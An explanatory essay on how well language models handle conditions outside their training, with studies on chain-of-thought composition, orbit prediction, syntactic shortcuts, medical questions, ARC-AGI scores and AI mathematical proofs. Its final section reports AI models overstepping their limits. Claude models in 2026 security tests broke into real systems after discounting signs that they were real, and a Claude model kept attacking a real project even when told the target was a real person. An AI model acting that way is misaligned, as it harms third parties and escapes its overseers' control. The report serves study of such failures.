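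Their examples include experienced nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies, who could sometimes tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it. Some of the cues the nurses used weren't in the textbooks. People who pick shares or make long-term political forecasts don't meet the conditions, because the cues available to them are too unreliable.

An expert's intuition, like a fitted model, depends on a stable relation between cues and outcomes, and can fail if that relation changes. The expert may not notice the failure, because confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, as Kahneman and Klein found. Quick feedback lets an expert learn the new relation, but this takes time and many cases. At the start of an epidemic of a new disease, even a doctor with thirty years of experience hasn't yet seen enough cases to learn from.

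## Do general-purpose language models share the weakness?

A large language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a vast collection of text. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions. The strongest models also learn to write out their reasoning before they answer (chain-of-thought reasoning). Users can describe a new task in a prompt instead of fitting a new model. Many of these models also accept images, although even mild distortions in an image can mislead them.

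Meehl's equation had no input for a broken leg, so the sociologist had to abandon the equation. Someone using a language model can write in the prompt that the professor broke a leg this morning. The model was trained on a lot of text about broken legs, so it can lower its estimate even if no record of cinema visits mentions one. An ordinary risk score estimates P(Y | X, C = c₀) and has no input for a change in conditions to c₁, whereas a prompt can describe c₁ in words.

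Telling a language model about a change isn't always enough for it to predict accurately. Suppose the hospital tells the model that it now immediately treats every patient who has a high blood test result. The model can infer from medical texts that the risk after a high result has fallen below 67%. But no text contains the new figure of 25%, which depends on how well the treatment works on this hospital's patients. A doctor would have the same difficulty until the first treatment outcomes came in.

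An answer can depend on knowledge from training, on facts in the prompt, or on facts that the model has to ask for. A model may have learned that a broken leg disrupts people's plans and still predict a 90% chance that someone with a broken leg will go to the cinema, because nobody mentioned the injury and the model didn't ask whether anything unusual had happened. Exam questions usually supply all the relevant facts, so they rarely reveal this weakness.

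In *AgentClinic*, a test of medical diagnosis, the model plays a doctor and has to find the facts itself. It can question a simulated patient or request measurements, up to 20 times in total, before it gives a diagnosis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 62% of the time, GPT-4 52% and Llama 3 70B 19%. Three human doctors averaged 54%, but that figure is too uncertain (±28.5 points) to rank them against the models. All three models are at least two years old.

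### New combinations of familiar steps

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on an artificial task, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The task uses two operations on short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The models had to perform two operations in a row and write the intermediate result.

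When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training data, the models got every case right. Zhao and colleagues then left one of the four possible pairs, such as moving the first letter twice, out of training. The training data still included each operation as both a first and a second step, but the models got only 0.01% of the new cases completely right. They wrote the intermediate steps correctly and then gave the wrong answer, because they followed the most similar pair from training. For example, replacing the letters of APPLE twice gives APPLE again. A model that wasn't trained on this pair might replace the letters once and then move the first one to the end, giving CCYRN.

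A correct answer can hide the same failure. Zhao and colleagues trained models only to replace the letters and then move the first one to the end, and tested them on the reverse order. The models always gave the right answer but got the intermediate step wrong, because they kept to the order from training. The answer was still right because both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make four.

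Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error on new data, and this bound rises with the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. Like the bound that Miller and colleagues discuss, it only limits how large the error can be, so the evidence that errors themselves grow with that distance comes from the experiments.

The models quickly overcame this failure when trained further on data in which as little as 0.015% of the examples showed the missing combination. They therefore seem to have been able to perform the steps already and to have lacked only a few examples of the combination. This fix requires someone to know which combination is missing and to have examples of it.

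The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights) and had learned only from strings of letters. In that respect, they resemble a hospital risk score more than a model trained on much of recorded text. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends in two broadly trained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, after fine-tuning them on the same artificial data. These results are better evidence about general-purpose models, but both models learned the task from narrow examples. The experiments don't show how a leading model would do if a prompt simply explained the two operations.

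### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also learn a task very well without learning the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict each planet's next position. The network had 109 million parameters and the same basic design as a language model. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

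Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict this force, then used a program that searches for a formula matching the network's predictions. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The same program found the correct law in the predictions of a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search program didn't cause the errors.

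Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always chose a legal next move. But when the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. It had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict legal moves.

Neither network had been trained on physics books, so Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general-purpose reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun and gave the strength of the gravitational force at ten of them, without identifying the numbers as forces. The models had to predict the other 440 numbers, and most of their predictions were poor.

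The calculation is short once someone recognises that the numbers are forces. In the published example, the sun is at (0, 0), and the force on a planet at (−26.06, −7.01) is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying this force by the squared distance, 728.3, gives 0.0212. This product stays the same throughout the orbit because the masses don't change. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the missing number must be 0.0212/656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

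All three models had learned from text that explains Newton's law, so they probably failed to apply knowledge they already had. Similarly, most of Gick and Holyoak's students could use the story of the general and the fortress only after a hint. The models received no hint. A test on five solar systems also can't show how often they would fail at other tasks.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) revisited Vafa and colleagues' experiment with specially trained networks and traced the failure to the network's design. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated them as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so it lacked the accurate distances it needed to calculate a force. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead. They also added small random errors to the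 positions in training so that the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes.

With these changes, what the network learned depended on how many earlier positions it could use. When it could use up to 100, its internal activity closely matched the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit, which is how the astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. When it could use only the last two, its activity closely matched the force.

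The network with 100 positions made more accurate predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points reduces the effect of small errors. But the force would be a better guide if an asteroid hit the planet and changed its course. The earlier positions would then lie on the planet's old ellipse, while the force would still depend only on its current position. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the force would work better in unfamiliar conditions.

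They limited the network to two positions because they already knew that, under Newton's laws, the last two positions determine the next one. A scientist looking for an unknown law would not have that knowledge. As with Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams, people supplied the assumption that made the difference.

### Familiar sentences and familiar answers

Language models can learn shortcuts from the form of a sentence. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) describes a model that answers "France" when asked where Paris is located. It gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with a similar grammatical pattern.

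Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples in which each type of fact, such as a book's author or the country a place is in, had its own grammatical pattern. The largest version completed 94% of the facts correctly when the test used the same pattern as in training. It did almost as well (93%) when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, which should have changed the answer. But when they expressed a fact in another type's pattern, accuracy fell to 40%. Larger models did not avoid the problem. The researchers created this shortcut by tying each pattern to one type of fact, so the experiment shows that models can learn such shortcuts but doesn't measure how often they do.

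Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in models that people already use. One task was to judge whether a short message was positive or negative. They sorted wordings of the instruction by whether a model had answered correctly with them, then replaced some words with synonyms. After this change, GPT-4o was right 69% of the time with the wordings that had worked before and 36% with those that had not. GPT-4o mini scored 100% and 44%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

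This comparison is weaker than it looks because the second set contains only wordings that the model had already failed on, so the model would probably do worse on them whatever caused the original mistakes. Separately, Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because nobody outside the companies knows whether those models were trained on the test's collection of instructions. They did not test any reasoning models.

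Familiar answers can mislead language models too. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions from a standard medical test and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of the questions. A model could still choose correctly by working out the original answer and finding that it wasn't listed, but not by recognising a familiar answer.

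All six models did worse. The two reasoning models fell the least, DeepSeek-R1 from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. The other four fell by 26 to 38 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B fell the most, from 81% to 43%.

Part of the drop may have occurred because the altered questions were harder, rather than because a pattern was missing. Choosing "None of the other answers" means rejecting every alternative, including any that seem acceptable. Medical questions often ask for the best next step, so the second-best step can look right once the best one is removed. Doctors might also score lower on the altered questions, but Bedi and colleagues did not test any doctors.

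The newest models in these experiments date from 2025. The reasoning models' smaller losses suggest that the problem was already shrinking, but the experiments cannot show how much of it remains in models from late 2026.

### Puzzles that people found easier

In Communications of the ACM, Felin and Sako make the much broader claim that AI has "no mechanism" for producing anything well beyond its training data. They support it with three kinds of puzzle that people solve easily.

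One test uses an alphabet in which b and u have swapped places. If "a u c d" becomes "a u c e", then "q r s t" should become "q r s b", because b now comes after t. Another test is a riddle about a girl called Alice, who has four brothers and one sister. When asked how many sisters Alice's brother has, many models answered one, leaving out Alice herself. Both tests come from studies published in 2024.

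The third is ARC, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to test whether a system can solve problems it hasn't met before. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. When Felin and Sako wrote, people were well ahead of every AI system, including o3. The organisation behind the tests, ARC Prize, has since published these results:

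| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
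| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Entrants in ARC Prize's public competition improved just as quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a best score of 24% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2025. A year later the best score was 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. It therefore tests whether a model can look for information it hasn't been given. When the test came out in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported that people scored 100% and the leading AI models 0.26%. Some models in the table do well when they are given examples but almost always fail when they have to explore. Inkling 2 Small, for instance, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on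 ARC-AGI-3.

The best models no longer have this weakness in the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-6 Astra with about 500 members of the public. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median included only people who had completed the level, which made it harder to beat.

Astra worked out rules for each game and kept track of them in a compact notation. In a separate test that let it write programs, it wrote one to find a route through a maze, others to deal with the maze's guards and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened, a check that a hospital's risk score lacks.

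Astra's score depended heavily on how much earlier information it retained. It scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in OpenAI's own set-up, which also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. A failure in unfamiliar conditions can therefore come from the software around a model rather than the model. The scores in the table may not all come from the same set-up, so small differences between them mean little.

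ARC Prize points out that models cannot memorise the hidden games. But developers can train on the public games and on others like them, which would make the format familiar. Models showed signs of such familiarity with the earlier puzzles. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis, reports that models used the correct colour codes for ARC grids without being told them.

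ARC Prize also warns that the games are much simpler than the real world. They have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. One observation can therefore establish a rule. In a hospital, two patients with the same test result may have different outcomes, so it takes many cases to learn that the risk has changed.

### Proofs of open problems

The clearest evidence that AI can go beyond its data comes from mathematics. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number of such pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Its training data could not have contained the answer, because nobody had found it. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (*OpenAI shifts the boundary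 of automated reasoning...*, The Decoder, May 2026).

GPT-5.6 Sol later proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). The model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026). It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

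The results refute the claim that a system trained on past data can only repeat or slightly vary it. A defender of Felin and Sako could reply that every proof follows from axioms and methods that were already in the training data. But people's proofs also follow from axioms and methods they have already learned, so this can't show that only people go beyond what they have learned. The results do not settle whether human judgement differs from AI in kind or only in breadth.

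Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because people or computers can check a proof. Suppose a model's attempts at a problem are independent and each has a 1% chance of being right. If a checker rejects every wrong attempt, 500 attempts give a 99% chance of finding a correct proof. Without a checker, picking one of the 500 at random gives only a 1% chance. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts after one day because of a sign error, which shows how quickly people can discover mistakes in mathematics.

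According to the summary of ARC Prize's analysis, automating a task reliably requires a model with enough knowledge of the subject and a dependable way to check its answers. Hospitals often meet only the first condition. They learn days later whether a prediction was right, and they never learn how the same patient would have done under a different treatment, so they can't compare many treatments for that patient and keep the one that worked.

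Mathematics also has no equivalent of concept shift. The risk after a high blood test result depends on how each hospital treats its patients, but a theorem's truth doesn't depend on where it is used. Proving theorems therefore tests whether a model can find something new under fixed rules, but not whether it can notice that the rules have changed.

A language model that succeeds at a hard task can still fail at one that looks much easier. In July 2026, after proving the cycle double cover conjecture, GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games that its developers were puzzled. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to a set-up that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. In one game, no leading model had got past the first of six levels. Sol completed all six once it could keep its reasoning and condense long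 histories, so the original set-up had kept it from using an ability it already had.

### When the prompt describes the wrong context

A prompt can also be wrong about the conditions. During security tests in 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a separate case, in which a Claude model attacked a real software project, misreading the context was not the whole explanation. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed that case for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person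 did not lower the attack rate, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.
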